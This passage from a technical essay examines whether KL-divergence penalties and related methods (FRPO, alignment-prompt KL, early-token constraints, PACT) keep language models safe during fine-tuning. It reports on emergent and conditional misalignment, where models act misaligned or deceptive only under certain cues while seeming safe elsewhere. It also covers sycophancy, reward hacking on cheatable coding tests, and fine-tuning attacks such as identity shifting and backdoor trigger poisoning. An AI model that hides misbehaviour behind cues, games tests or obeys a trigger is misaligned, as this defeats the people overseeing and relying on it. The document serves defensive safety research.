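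The advantage reverses when the reference model almost never complies. If its compliance rate is one in a billion and the tuned model's is 50%, the divergence is 9.7 nats with the tuned model first and only 0.69 with the reference model first. The usual direction, with the tuned model first, therefore works better for a developer who worries about dangerous answers that the reference model would practically never give. In either direction, rare prompts still have little effect on the average. If the affected prompts make up 0.1% of the total, the flip to 90% adds 0.0022 nats with the reference model first and 0.0038 in the usual order.

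### Average KL as a predictor of forgetting

These calculations show what could happen within a given average KL. The strongest objection is that real training may be much more predictable. *RL's Razor* reports that KL on the new task predicts forgetting, and calls this an "empirical forgetting law". If the same holds for safety, a developer could use the average KL as a warning, though not as a guarantee.

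The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or the use of software tools, and a 7B robotics model on picking up a can. They trained dozens of models with different settings, some by supervised fine-tuning and some by reinforcement learning with a 0-or-1 reward and no KL penalty. They then measured how far the language models' scores fell on six unrelated benchmarks.

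Fully training large models many times is expensive, so the researchers also built a small version of the problem. They trained a three-layer network to classify pictures of clothing and to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones. For an even digit, any even label counted as correct, so many different output distributions could solve the task perfectly. They then trained the network further on digits alone and checked how well it still recognised clothing.

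In the small network, a quadratic curve in KL explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, and the same curve fitted both training methods. For the language models, it explained 71%. The paper attributes the weaker fit to noise in the estimates of KL and accuracy. Other measures, such as the size of the weight changes, did not correlate consistently with forgetting.

A further test supports a causal reading. In the small network, the researchers could identify the correct labels closest in KL to the starting model. Supervised training on those labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning. This suggests that forgetting depends on how far the training target is from the starting model, and that a method which finds nearby solutions will cause less forgetting.

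The six benchmarks cover common-sense reasoning, general knowledge, truthfulness, instruction-following and programming, but none tests whether a model refuses harmful requests. Truthfulness is the closest to safety, but a model can answer factual questions truthfully and still explain how to make a weapon. Refusals may also be more fragile than general knowledge if they depend on a few opening tokens. The law uses KL with the reference model as the first argument, whereas the usual penalty puts the fine-tuned model first, so the law doesn't translate directly into a value for that penalty.

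*Retaining by Doing* later found a weaker relationship. It estimated KL in the same direction from 100 evaluation examples per model. The correlation between KL and losses on other tasks was 0.52, so a linear fit explains only about 27% of the variation. The paper describes the link between KL and forgetting as "still not fully understood".

Sabbaghi and colleagues come closer to testing the law on safety. In their GSM8K runs, the safety reward fell as KL grew, which suggests that average KL carries some information about safety. But the larger models kept more of their safety reward than the smaller ones, so the same KL value can correspond to different amounts of damage.

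If the law is accurate, it supports a tighter global penalty. But it also means that the domain shift itself reduces safety, so fine-tuning for a domain that needs a large change would always make the model somewhat less safe.

### Training the starting model to withstand drift

Sabbaghi and colleagues instead accept that an average KL limit allows bad outcomes and try to make them less bad. Their worst-case method, Fine-tuning Robust Policy Optimization (FRPO), changes the safety training that produces the aligned model $\pi$, before anyone fine-tunes it for a domain.

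The worst model $Q$ within the KL limit, whose reward the training tries to keep high, has a simple form. It is the reward-tilted reference with the sign reversed, $Q(y \mid x) \propto \pi(y \mid x)\,e^{-r(x,y)/\lambda}$, so it gives extra probability to low-reward responses. The setting $\lambda$ is the price of KL for this imagined opponent. Substituting $Q$ back into the problem means that training no longer has to search for the opponent, and for each prompt it maximises

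$$-\lambda \ln \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[e^{-r(x,y)/\lambda}\big],$$

along with an ordinary KL penalty towards the model as it was before safety training. A very large $\lambda$ gives back the plain average reward, while a small one puts more weight on the worst responses.

Suppose a refusal earns 1 and a compliant response earns 0. Reducing compliance from 1% to 0.1% raises the average reward only from 0.990 to 0.999, but with $\lambda = 0.2$ it raises the FRPO objective from 0.82 to 0.97. FRPO therefore rewards removing the last few harmful responses much more than ordinary training does, because a small change in KL could make them common again.

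The gain in KL is modest. After this improvement, a flip to 90% compliance would produce a KL of 5.89 nats on safety prompts instead of 3.82. If safety prompts make up 0.1% of all prompts, the flip would still add only 0.0059 nats to the average. FRPO may well help more than this, because the effect of later training also depends on how easily it can change the refusals through the shared weights.

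Sabbaghi and colleagues trained a Mistral model and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless prompts, once with FRPO and once with standard GRPO. They then fine-tuned the resulting models on general instructions (Alpaca) or school mathematics (GSM8K), without any KL penalty, and averaged the results over three runs. After fine-tuning, the FRPO models refused more harmful requests than the GRPO models. The difference was largest for Mistral on mathematics, where FRPO slowed the loss of safety but didn't stop it.

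The FRPO models kept their safety without learning less. Mistral's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 48.7% to 56.2% after FRPO safety training, and from 48.4% to 55.5% after GRPO. During fine-tuning on Alpaca, GRPO models had the higher safety reward while KL was small, as expected from training on the average, but they fell below the FRPO models as KL grew. Two models with the same KL from their starting points can therefore retain different amounts of safety, depending on how the starting points were trained.

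A second experiment tested mathematical ability instead of safety. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 73.0% on a mathematics test whether it was trained with GRPO or with FRPO at $\lambda = 2$. Fine-tuning on 25,000 programming examples then lowered the GRPO version's score to 42.3% and the FRPO version's to 64.5%. Both versions then scored about 62% on a programming test, so FRPO's protection again barely reduced new learning.

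These are good results, but the worst-case guarantee is narrower than it may seem. Half the prompts in the safety training are harmful, so a limit on average divergence allows the average on harmful prompts to reach at most twice that limit. If harmful prompts make up only 0.1% of the downstream data, their average can reach a thousand times the limit. A domain fine-tune could therefore stay within the same limit and still be far outside the set of models that the safety training protected against.

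Averaging over tokens causes a similar problem. Sabbaghi and colleagues derive the objective for KL over whole responses but choose $\lambda$ using KL per token. Their approximate formula makes the best $\lambda$ equal to the standard deviation of the reward divided by $\sqrt{2\varepsilon}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the KL limit. With their standard deviation of 0.07, a $\lambda$ of 0.2 corresponds to a limit of about 0.06 nats. That is within the usual range for fine-tuning if the limit is per token, but less than a sixtieth of the flip's KL if it is per response. The choice of 0.2 doesn't rest on this formula alone, because it also did best when they compared several values on Mistral and Qwen.

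The safety experiments used harmless fine-tuning data, so the results may not extend to data that teach harmful answers. Reinforcement learning for helpfulness was harder to withstand and made all the models less safe, partly because they learned to write longer responses and so gave more detailed answers to harmful requests. Smaller values of $\lambda$ preserved more safety but slightly reduced helpfulness. In another test, including fresh responses to 5% of the safety-training prompts in mathematics fine-tuning further protected the FRPO model, even though it had already been trained to withstand drift.

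## Safety contexts that the penalty never measures

If the training data for a narrow domain contain no safety prompts, the average KL does not bound the unsafe rate. The same problem arises when a familiar request appears in an unfamiliar setting, such as under a different system prompt (a developer's standing instructions, placed before the conversation) or with access to software tools. How much this matters depends on the fourth premise, that fine-tuning changes behaviour on prompts outside the domain.

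### Weight changes that cost almost no KL

Latif and colleagues use a standard approximation to explain what the penalty misses. Let $u$ be the change in the model's weights since the start of fine-tuning. For small changes,

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\theta_{\mathrm{ref}}+u}\,\|\,\pi_{\theta_{\mathrm{ref}}})\big] \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,u^\top F\,u,$$

$$F = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\; y \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[\nabla_\theta \ln \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\nabla_\theta \ln \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)^\top\big].$$

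The approximation starts with the squared term because KL is at its minimum, zero, when the weights haven't changed. The matrix $F$ is the Fisher information, which measures how strongly each weight, or combination of weights, affects the probabilities of responses to the training prompts. A weight change that hardly affects those probabilities adds almost nothing to the average KL, even if it transforms the model's responses to other prompts.

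Consider a model with only two weights, $a$ and $b$, both starting at zero. On domain prompts, the log-odds of the style that the developer wants equal $a$, so the model starts at 50%. On safety prompts, the log-odds of complying equal $-4.6 + b$, so the model starts at 1%. If the training data contain only domain prompts, then

$$F = \begin{pmatrix} 0.25 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \tfrac{1}{2}\,u^\top F\,u = 0.125\,a^2.$$

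The weight $b$ has dropped out. Raising it by 6.8 takes compliance from 1% to 90% and adds nothing to the KL.

But training on this domain would never raise $b$, because the domain reward doesn't depend on it either. A free change is a danger only if something pushes the weights that way. In a real network, most weights that affect safety prompts probably have at least a small effect on domain prompts too. Suppose the log-odds of the wanted style are $a + 0.01b$. Plain gradient ascent moves each weight in proportion to its effect, so $b$ moves 1% as far as $a$. Adam, a common optimiser for language models, rescales each weight's steps by the size of its recent gradients, so here the two weights move about equally far. If training continues until the model uses the wanted style 90% of the time, the results are:

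| Optimiser | Final $a$ | Final $b$ | KL on domain prompts (nats) | Compliance with harmful requests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain gradient ascent | 2.20 | 0.02 | 0.37 | 1.0% |
| Adam | 2.18 | 2.18 | 0.37 | 8.2% |

The KL is the same in both rows because it depends only on the sum $a + 0.01b$. A KL penalty would limit that sum, but it would be the same for both ways of reaching it. If $b$ affected the domain style in the opposite direction, Adam would lower $b$ and make the model safer. The Fisher formula therefore shows how damage could go unpenalized, but not whether fine-tuning causes any.

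### A KL measured under a safety prompt

Latif and colleagues' own experiment had this kind of gap. They tried to restore safety in VibeThinker-3B, a small model tuned for reasoning, using GRPO with a KL coefficient of 0.04. They trained it on 800 harmful and 200 harmless requests, rewarding it for refusing the harmful ones and helping with the harmless ones. During training, a safety system prompt told the model to refuse dangerous requests. They removed this prompt for the tests because people who download an open model may not include it.

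The logged KL stayed below about 0.0019 nats per token. Without the system prompt, 15.25% of the trained model's responses were unsafe (244 of 1,600), compared with 15.44% of the starting model's (247 of 1,600). The 95% interval for the difference runs from a fall of 1.9 percentage points to a rise of 1.6.

In this experiment, the trainer computed the KL with the safety prompt in place, and a model can stay close to its reference under that prompt while changing a great deal without it. The small KL therefore did not guarantee that the tested unsafe rate would stay near 15%, although it did. The experiment was a single run, and it is an unusual test of the fourth premise because the training was meant to make the model safer.

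Even if the logged figure had been measured under the safety prompt, it would have guaranteed little about the unsafe rate. Responses averaged about 770 tokens, so 0.0019 nats per token comes to about 1.5 nats per response. At that level, Pinsker's inequality still allows the unsafe rate to change by more than 80 percentage points. The logged figure was also only a rough measure of KL, because the trainer sampled responses with one set of probabilities and scored them with another.

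On 200 mathematics problems, accuracy fell from 93.0% to 88.0%, mostly because the trained model more often failed to finish with an answer. The drop is borderline statistically significant (p = 0.052), but a developer who looked only at the KL log would have had no reason to check for it.

Safety can also depend heavily on context even when the weights don't change. Latif and colleagues tested Qwen3 models with "thinking" mode off and on. Turning it on raised the 1.7-billion-parameter model's share of unsafe answers from 31.7% to 40.8%. Rewording harmful requests had a larger effect. Qwen2.5-1.5B complied with 13.1% of them in their original form and 91.5% under the most effective of 20 rewordings. A developer therefore has to compare the tuned and reference models in the same context, but there are far too many contexts to include them all in a penalty.

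One alternative is to directly limit how far the weights move. Latif and colleagues' preferred method adds random noise to the weights, moves towards the noisy versions that score best, and pulls every weight back towards its starting value. This pull, called anchored weight decay, is equivalent to replacing $F$ with the identity matrix, so it doesn't depend on the training prompts. In the two-weight example, it favours the safer row of the table, where the weights move least in total to reach the wanted style.

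With the same data and random seed, the anchored model gave unsafe responses 9.9% of the time and the unanchored one 13.8%. That is encouraging, but the training again rewarded safety. The anchor provides no guarantee either, unless the developer knows how much the unsafe rate changes when the weights move, and Latif and colleagues did not estimate this.

### Misalignment that appears only in some contexts

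Betley and colleagues' original discovery of emergent misalignment, in models trained to write insecure code, is much stronger evidence for the fourth premise. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reviews this work and describes two control experiments. In one, the model learned to answer the same prompts with secure code. In the other, it learned to write the same insecure code, but the prompts gave a legitimate reason for wanting it, such as teaching a class. Neither model showed broad misalignment on the standard questions.

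Ordinary domain data may therefore be much less dangerous than data in which the assistant quietly harms the user. The result also doesn't show that a KL penalty failed, because the review does not report that Betley and colleagues used one.

Dubiński and colleagues then asked whether common remedies remove emergent misalignment or only hide it. One remedy is to mix the harmful data with harmless data. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and helpful chat, and put the usual open-ended questions to the models. They then asked the same questions with a system prompt that told the model to fill in a template and format its answer as a Python string. These are the shares of misaligned answers:

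| Model | Insecure code in the mixture | Ordinary questions | Same questions with the coding prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 20% | under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | under 2.1% | 43.3% |

The system prompt contained no harmful request and resembled the training data only in its format. This pattern is called conditional misalignment because the misaligned behaviour appears only when the prompt contains a cue from training.

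The cue can also be a topic. In another experiment, 20% of the training data were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were normal recipes without fish. The tuned GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to "Hey I feel bored on a road trip", but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the prompt mentioned a fishing trip instead. Its score on a test of truthfulness matched the original model's, so that test would not have revealed the problem.

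Adding harmless data afterwards worked better than mixing it in. After 10,000 further examples of good chat behaviour, a GPT-4o model trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers only 0.41% of the time under the coding prompt, though this was still about ten times its rate without the prompt. The control with legitimate requests was more misaligned than it had seemed, at least for GPT-4.1. When the questions had a similar educational framing, 7.1% of that model's answers were misaligned, while models trained on secure code stayed near zero.

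Dubiński and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning, and the settings they give for these runs do not include a KL penalty. Their results show how far behaviour can move in contexts that a test leaves out, and therefore what an average KL over ordinary chat prompts could miss, but they do not show how well a penalty would have prevented the change. Suppose the original GPT-4o gives a misaligned answer under the coding prompt once in 1,000 attempts. A rise to 22.3% then requires a KL divergence of at least 1.0 nats in that context, and an average over ordinary chat prompts would include none of it.

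Anthropic reported in late 2025 that models became more broadly misaligned after reinforcement learning on coding tasks with tests they could cheat. Further training with human feedback made the models look safe in ordinary chat, but they remained misaligned in agentic tasks, where a model takes actions with tools. Dubiński and colleagues count this as conditional misalignment, but they don't say in their account whether the training included a KL penalty. Attempts to reproduce the broader misalignment with open models have had mixed results.

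These findings also make the earlier results of Kaczér and colleagues less reassuring. Mixing in selected safety data worked well in their tests, but mixing is the remedy that hid misalignment in GPT-4o. Their open-ended questions came in several formats, but none were about law, medicine or security, so a model that misbehaved only when a question mentioned a legal matter would have passed. The models they trained with a KL penalty could have passed for the same reason, so both methods need testing with cues from the training domain.

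### When a penalty on domain data protects other contexts

A penalty on domain prompts can still limit change on prompts it never measures, because fine-tuning changes weights that are shared between contexts. In Kaczér and colleagues' tests, such a penalty cut emergent misalignment on unrelated questions by at least 91%.

The models' internal workings suggest how this could happen. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) compared models' activations, the values a network computes while processing a prompt, before and after narrow fine-tuning. The shifts on training prompts and on the broader test questions had moderate to high overlap. Other work reviewed in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) found that a single rank-1 adapter, about the smallest possible change to a weight matrix, is enough to cause broad misalignment. If one shift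 inside the model changes both the domain answers and the answers to unrelated questions, limiting that shift in the domain also limits it elsewhere.

In the two-weight example, suppose $b$ affects domain prompts as strongly as it affects safety prompts. Raising $b$ by 6.8 would then add about 0.68 nats of KL on every domain prompt, unless $a$ changed to compensate. In the example with one safety prompt in a thousand, the same change in compliance added only 0.0038 nats to the average. Shared features can therefore give the penalty far more influence over safety behaviour than the proportion of safety prompts suggests.

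I expect this protection to fail in three situations. The simplest is when fine-tuning changes features that domain prompts don't activate. Contract drafting may never involve running commands on a computer, so a penalty computed on contract prompts may barely measure changes in how the model behaves when it can run them.

The protection also fails if the domain shift requires the same internal change that causes the harm. The penalty can then prevent the harm only by blocking the domain shift, as it partly did for Kaczér and colleagues' harmful datasets. Weakening the penalty so that the model can learn the new domain would also allow the harm.

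Finally, one change in the weights can cancel another on the measured prompts but not elsewhere. When $b$ rises by 6.8 in the example above, lowering $a$ by 6.8 returns the domain KL to zero and leaves compliance at 90%. The domain reward doesn't favour this pair of changes, but a large model has many more weights that could combine in this way. Conditional misalignment shows that models can learn to behave normally in one context and badly in another.

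It is less clear how easily training finds a solution that stays within the domain. Zhang and colleagues tried different learning schedules for one narrow fine-tuning task and found no strong runs with better broad alignment and a similar or lower training loss. But *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* cites work by Soligo and colleagues (2026) that used a KL term to look for changes that avoid broad misalignment. The narrow solution may therefore exist but need a training objective that favours it.

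Zhang and colleagues also found early signs that a developer could predict which contexts are at risk. The model's activations on test questions before any narrow fine-tuning helped predict how aligned its answers would be afterward. If this holds up, a developer could use it to choose which contexts to test.

### Reference models in unfamiliar situations

Even if a developer could measure KL in every context, the penalty would be only as useful as the reference model's behaviour there. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* argues that a reference model gives weak guidance in situations unlike any in its training data. The paper studies an ideal reference model that learns, by watching a trusted person, to predict what that person would do. The KL limit in the paper takes the worst case over everything the agent might observe, including new situations.

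The ideal imitator weights its hypotheses about the trusted person, favouring those that a short computer program can express. For any hypothesis that fits the data so far, there is another that makes the same predictions until some new event $E$, and then predicts behaviour that earns close to the maximum reward. Because $E$ has never happened, the data so far cannot distinguish them. If the second hypothesis requires a program $\Delta$ bits longer, its weight is at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times that of the first.

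The imitator must therefore give the reward-seeking behaviour some probability after $E$, even if the trusted person would never act that way. Reinforcement learning can raise this probability to one while adding at most about $\Delta$ bits of KL, or $0.69\,\Delta$ nats. The paper's main theorem bounds $\Delta$ by a small constant plus the lengths of the shortest programs that specify the reward, the event and a target level of performance. If this bound is 30 bits, a KL limit of 21 nats would permit the switch to reward-seeking.

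More training data helps very little. As the data grows, the simplest event it doesn't contain takes longer to describe, but the paper proves that this length grows extremely slowly. Running the agent for longer doesn't raise the bound either, because the agent incurs the penalty only once, when it switches.

The paper's experiment with a Mixtral language model showed a similar pattern. When the researchers lengthened the conversations but kept the total KL budget the same, the agent's empty replies were about as frequent as before under the 10-nat limit and more frequent under the 20-nat limit. The longer conversations had a lower KL per token, so a developer who watched only that figure could have thought the model had become more like its reference.

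A related problem is that a tuned model can be close to the reference model but far from the people the reference model imitates. Suppose the trusted person never helps with a certain attack, but the reference model helps one time in 1,000 because its training data had too few examples to rule out helping. A tuned model that copies the reference model exactly has a KL of zero from it but an infinite KL from the trusted person.

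The theorem applies only loosely to ordinary fine-tuning. Nobody can compute the ideal imitator, and the theorem proves only that a reward-seeking policy exists within the limit, not that training will find it. The paper acknowledges that its experiment doesn't directly confirm the theory. Mixtral was also a plain predictive model, while an aligned reference model has had safety training that may extend to new situations. But if that training was mostly chat, the reference model may not behave safely in an unfamiliar agentic task, and a KL penalty can't add safe behavior that the reference lacks.

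The same paper gives a strong argument for KL. If the reference model gives an action zero probability, any tuned model that sometimes takes that action has infinite KL, so a finite limit keeps the action impossible. Other measures of distance lack this property. For example, a limit on total variation, which measures how much probability has moved, would let a model shift 1% of its probability to something the trusted person would never do. The paper proves that under a total variation limit, only actions that maximise the flawed reward become more likely.

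However, language models rarely give any response a probability of exactly zero, and under a cap, a tiny probability is less safe than zero. If the reference gives a response with probability $e^{-1000}$, a cap of 10 nats on that prompt still lets the fine-tuned model give it about 1% of the time. A fixed penalty protects better in this case, because at $\beta = 0.1$ a reward advantage of 1 multiplies the odds by only $e^{10}$, which leaves the response practically impossible. Both the cap and the penalty protect only the prompts on which the trainer computes the KL, unless shared weights extend the protection to others.

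To get true zeros, the paper proposes a more cautious reference model. This model gives each action its lowest probability under any plausible hypothesis, instead of averaging over the hypotheses. If an action's probabilities under three plausible hypotheses are 1%, 0.1% and zero, the model uses zero. As long as the true description of the trusted person is among the plausible hypotheses, a KL limit relative to this model is at least as strict as one relative to the person. The model's action probabilities may add up to less than one, and the remainder is the probability that the model requests human help. No one yet has a practical way to build such a model at the scale of a modern language model.

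## Adding divergence terms for safety prompts and safety tokens

A developer can compute the KL term only on chosen prompts or tokens where safety behaviour shows, and can apply a similar penalty to chosen features inside the model. The domain data then carry little or no penalty, so the developer can adjust how strongly the model retains its safety behaviour without also limiting how much it adapts to the domain.

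### KL on a small set of alignment prompts

For supervised fine-tuning, the simplest version adds a second set of prompts, $\mathcal{A}$, on which the reference model behaves well:

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\ln\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big] \;+\; \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{A}}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

This is the penalised loss given at the start, with the KL averaged over $\mathcal{A}$ instead of the training data $\mathcal{D}$. In the numerical example, the flip to 90% compliance added 0.0038 nats to an average over all prompts. If $\mathcal{A}$ contains only safety prompts, the same flip adds the full 3.82 nats, and the 10-nat domain shift adds nothing. A cap of 0.0413 nats on this average would guarantee at most 5% compliance on the prompts in $\mathcal{A}$ while leaving the model free to change on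 domain prompts. How far this protection extends beyond the prompts in $\mathcal{A}$ is an open question.

Researchers tested this objective in 2025, using alignment sets that were less than a quarter of the size of the training data and covered only some of the contexts where problems could appear. In their first experiment, they trained Qwen3-8B on harmful medical advice, aiming for a model that gave bad advice on medical questions and behaved normally everywhere else. The alignment set held about 300 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers. A judge model scored answers from 0 to 100, and the researchers counted any score below 80 as misaligned because the model never scored that low before this training.

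They compared seven ways of using the alignment data or other knowledge of the aligned model:

- mixing the examples into the training data, at normal or increased weight;
- the KL penalty above;
- a penalty on changes in the model's internal activations on the alignment examples;
- gradient projection, which removes from each update the part that lies along the gradient on the alignment data;
- direct preference optimisation, which trains the model to favour the better of two answers more strongly than the reference model does;
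- O-LoRA, which trains separate adapters for the two datasets and keeps them orthogonal;
- Safe LoRA, which adjusts the weight changes using the difference between an aligned model and its base model.

Every method gave up some task performance for alignment. The KL penalty offered the best trade-off on the medical data, and longer training improved that trade-off. Plain mixing did not prevent broad misalignment, and weighting the alignment examples heavily enough to prevent it also reduced what the model learned.

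The poor result for mixing may have a simple cause. If the responses in the alignment set come from the reference model itself, the ordinary training loss on them is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)}\big[-\ln\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big] = \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\big) + \text{constant},$$

so mixing in such responses is a KL penalty with the reference model first. The researchers had taken their responses from an existing preference dataset, where some "preferred" answers were only better than the rejected ones and not very good in themselves. Mixing therefore taught the habits of that dataset, while the KL term preserved the reference model's own. This may also explain why interleaved safety data did so well for Kaczér and colleagues, who selected answers that the aligned model already found natural.

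### How far the protection spreads

In the second experiment, the researchers used a harmless-looking dataset to train a Gemma model with about two billion parameters to find greatest common divisors. Some examples asked for the answer directly. In others, the user proposed an answer, always a correct one, and asked for confirmation. The model got better at these problems and at related ones it had not trained on, but it also became sycophantic. It confirmed users' wrong answers even on problems it solved correctly when asked directly. The sycophancy was strongest in mathematics but also appeared in questions about capital cities and medical advice.

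The researchers' alignment data consisted of examples in which the assistant corrects a user's mistake about a capital city. Data of this kind helped mainly with closely related topics, and only alignment data about greatest common divisors reduced sycophancy on that topic. The confidence intervals were wide, so the ranking of the seven methods is less certain in this experiment than on the medical data.

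A smaller test shows the same pattern more cleanly. The researchers taught Gemma a rule that assigned a colour to a point on a plane, with a trigger word from one of seven categories in each prompt. Once the model had learned the rule perfectly, they reversed the colours for one category, positive emotions, and trained on that category alone. Accuracy on all the other categories fell to zero. When they added examples with a single trigger word from another category and the original colours, the model learned that word but improved little elsewhere. With five words from one category, it also recovered some accuracy in categories that the extra data left out. These runs mixed in extra data instead of using a KL penalty, but they suggest that a few varied examples protect much more than many copies of one.

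If a developer fine-tunes a model on contracts, a KL penalty on harmful requests may do little to stop the model from agreeing with a client's mistaken reading of a clause. The alignment set needs examples close to the fine-tuning domain as well as the usual safety prompts.

### Confining a behaviour to one domain

Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, used a KL penalty on other domains to keep the effects of training on bad medical advice from spreading to them. They trained on 6,000 examples. Ordinary fine-tuning produced bad advice on about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general ones. Diluting the data with good advice from other domains did not separate the two behaviours. The model was still broadly misaligned when only a sixth of the data was bad advice, and below that share it learned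 neither behaviour well.

The researchers then wrote examples of good and bad advice in non-medical domains and penalised KL divergence from the original chat model on that text. The resulting models gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time but gave no misaligned answers to the general questions. One version trained only a steering vector (a fixed vector added to the model's activations) and worked best with a penalty strength of one million. Raw strengths are hard to compare across codebases, but a global penalty anywhere near that size would stop most learning. This penalty left the medical behaviour intact because it wasn't applied to any medical prompts.

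When the researchers removed the KL term and continued training on the medical data, the model became generally misaligned again. The general solution reached a lower training loss than the narrow one with a smaller change to the weights, and its loss rose more slowly when they added random noise to the trained weights.

One untested explanation is that a narrow model has to classify each question as medical or not. Suppose it assigns a 95% probability to a question about diet being medical, and so multiplies the probability of the demonstrated bad answer by 0.95. Its loss on that example is then $-\ln 0.95 \approx 0.05$ nats higher than that of a model that gives bad advice on everything. Training on medical data alone would slightly favour the general solution on each such example.

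A provider that protects a model this way would therefore have to keep the KL term in every later round of training on the same kind of data, which it cannot do once customers have the weights. The danger may be smaller for a harmless domain, where the training data are less likely to teach the model a general bad habit. The result of zero applies only to the standard general questions, which can miss conditional misalignment, so general questions with a medical cue would be a harder test.

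### Stronger limits on the first tokens

Choosing prompts requires a guess about where safety will matter. Qi and colleagues chose token positions instead. Their measurements had shown that refusals depend heavily on the first few tokens of a response, so they limited change at those positions on every training example. Their objective minimises

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\sum_t \frac{2}{\beta_t}\ln\sigma\!\left(\beta_t\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}\right), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

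The formula contains no separate KL term, but Qi and colleagues derive it from a reinforcement-learning objective with a KL penalty of strength $\beta_t$ at position $t$. Its effect is easier to see in the gradient. Let $r_t$ be the tuned model's probability for the demonstrated token divided by the reference model's. The gradient at each position is the ordinary training gradient multiplied by

$$w_t = \frac{2}{1+r_t^{\,\beta_t}}.$$

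At the start $r_t = 1$ and the weight is 1, so training begins as usual. As the demonstrated token becomes more probable, the weight shrinks at a rate that depends on $\beta_t$:

| $\beta_t$ | Positions | Weight when the token is 10 times as probable | 100 times | 1,000 times |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.48 | 0.18 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 2 to 5 | 0.02 | 0.0002 | 0.000002 |
| 0.1 | 6 onwards | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.67 |

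The model learns almost freely from the sixth token on. At positions 2 to 5, learning nearly stops once a token is ten times as probable as it was before fine-tuning. The weight on each token's gradient never reaches zero, so the objective slows change but doesn't limit how far it can go.

Qi and colleagues tried this on three attacks and three ordinary tasks. In one attack, identity shifting, the data teach the model that it is an absolutely obedient agent. In another, backdoor poisoning, the model learns to refuse harmful requests unless they contain a trigger phrase. These are the results for Llama-2-7B-Chat, which started with an unsafe rate of 1.5% or less on the attack measures without a trigger and 1.7% with one:

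| Fine-tuning data | Unsafe rate, ordinary | Unsafe rate, constrained | Task score, before | Ordinary | Constrained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 harmful examples | 88.9% | 4.6% | – | – | – |
| Identity shifting | 79.5% | 8.1% | – | – | – |
| Backdoor, with trigger | 90.9% | 10.9% | – | – | – |
| Dialogue summaries (Samsum) | 23.4% | 3.2% | 25.5 | 51.7 | 50.1 |
| Database queries (SQL) | 15.4% | 3.2% | 14.9 | 99.1 | 98.5 |
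| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 3.3% | 2.0% | 25.5 | 41.7 | 37.4 |

The summaries and database queries contained no safety prompts, so most of the protection there must have come through shared weights. The constraint did little harm to performance on those two tasks, but on GSM8K it removed about a quarter of the gain. Gemma-1.1-7B, however, scored 63.6% on GSM8K with the constraint and 63.3% without it.

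The early-token objective gave worse results on newer models. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) used it to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 4,500 GSM8K problems mixed with 500 harmful examples. The model scored 56.0% on GSM8K, no better than its 56.6% before training, and its unsafe rate on HarmBench rose from 7.0% to 80.0%. The constraint was therefore too strict for the model to improve at the task and too weak to keep it safe. However, the paper was testing the objective as a rival to its own method, and it used five times as many harmful examples as the original attack.

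### PACT: KL on 50 safety tokens

Wang and colleagues' own method, PACT, selects tokens by identity rather than position. The researchers had an aligned model answer harmful prompts, then computed how much more probable each vocabulary token was under that model than under its base model, averaged over all positions. They kept the 50 tokens with the largest difference. The top ten include "I", "Such", "cannot", "but" and "assistant".

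A test of the chosen safety tokens changed their scores while Qwen2.5-7B generated responses. Raising the scores cut the unsafe rate from 33.5% to 0.5%, while raising the scores of 50 random tokens left it at 35.0%. Blocking the safety tokens raised the unsafe rate only to 41.5%. Raising these tokens' scores is therefore a good way to push a model towards refusing, but the model can often refuse without them.

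During fine-tuning, PACT adds a KL term over these tokens alone. At each position it forms a target from the reference model's probabilities and each token's difference score $d(v)$,

$$q(v)=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(v)\,d(v)}{\sum_{v'\in\mathcal{S}}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(v')\,d(v')}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{safety}}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{v\in\mathcal{S}} q(v)\ln\frac{q(v)}{p_\theta(v)},$$

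where $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of 50 tokens and $p_\theta$ is the tuned model's distribution over them. The total loss is the ordinary one plus three times this term.

The target weights the reference model's probabilities by each token's score. If two tokens are equally probable under the reference model and their scores are in the ratio 3 to 1, the target gives them 75% and 25%. The term therefore pushes the model towards the most refusal-like tokens even before it has drifted. This may be why Llama-3.1-8B became safer than it started, with its HarmBench rate falling from 9.5% to zero after training on data that included 500 harmful examples.

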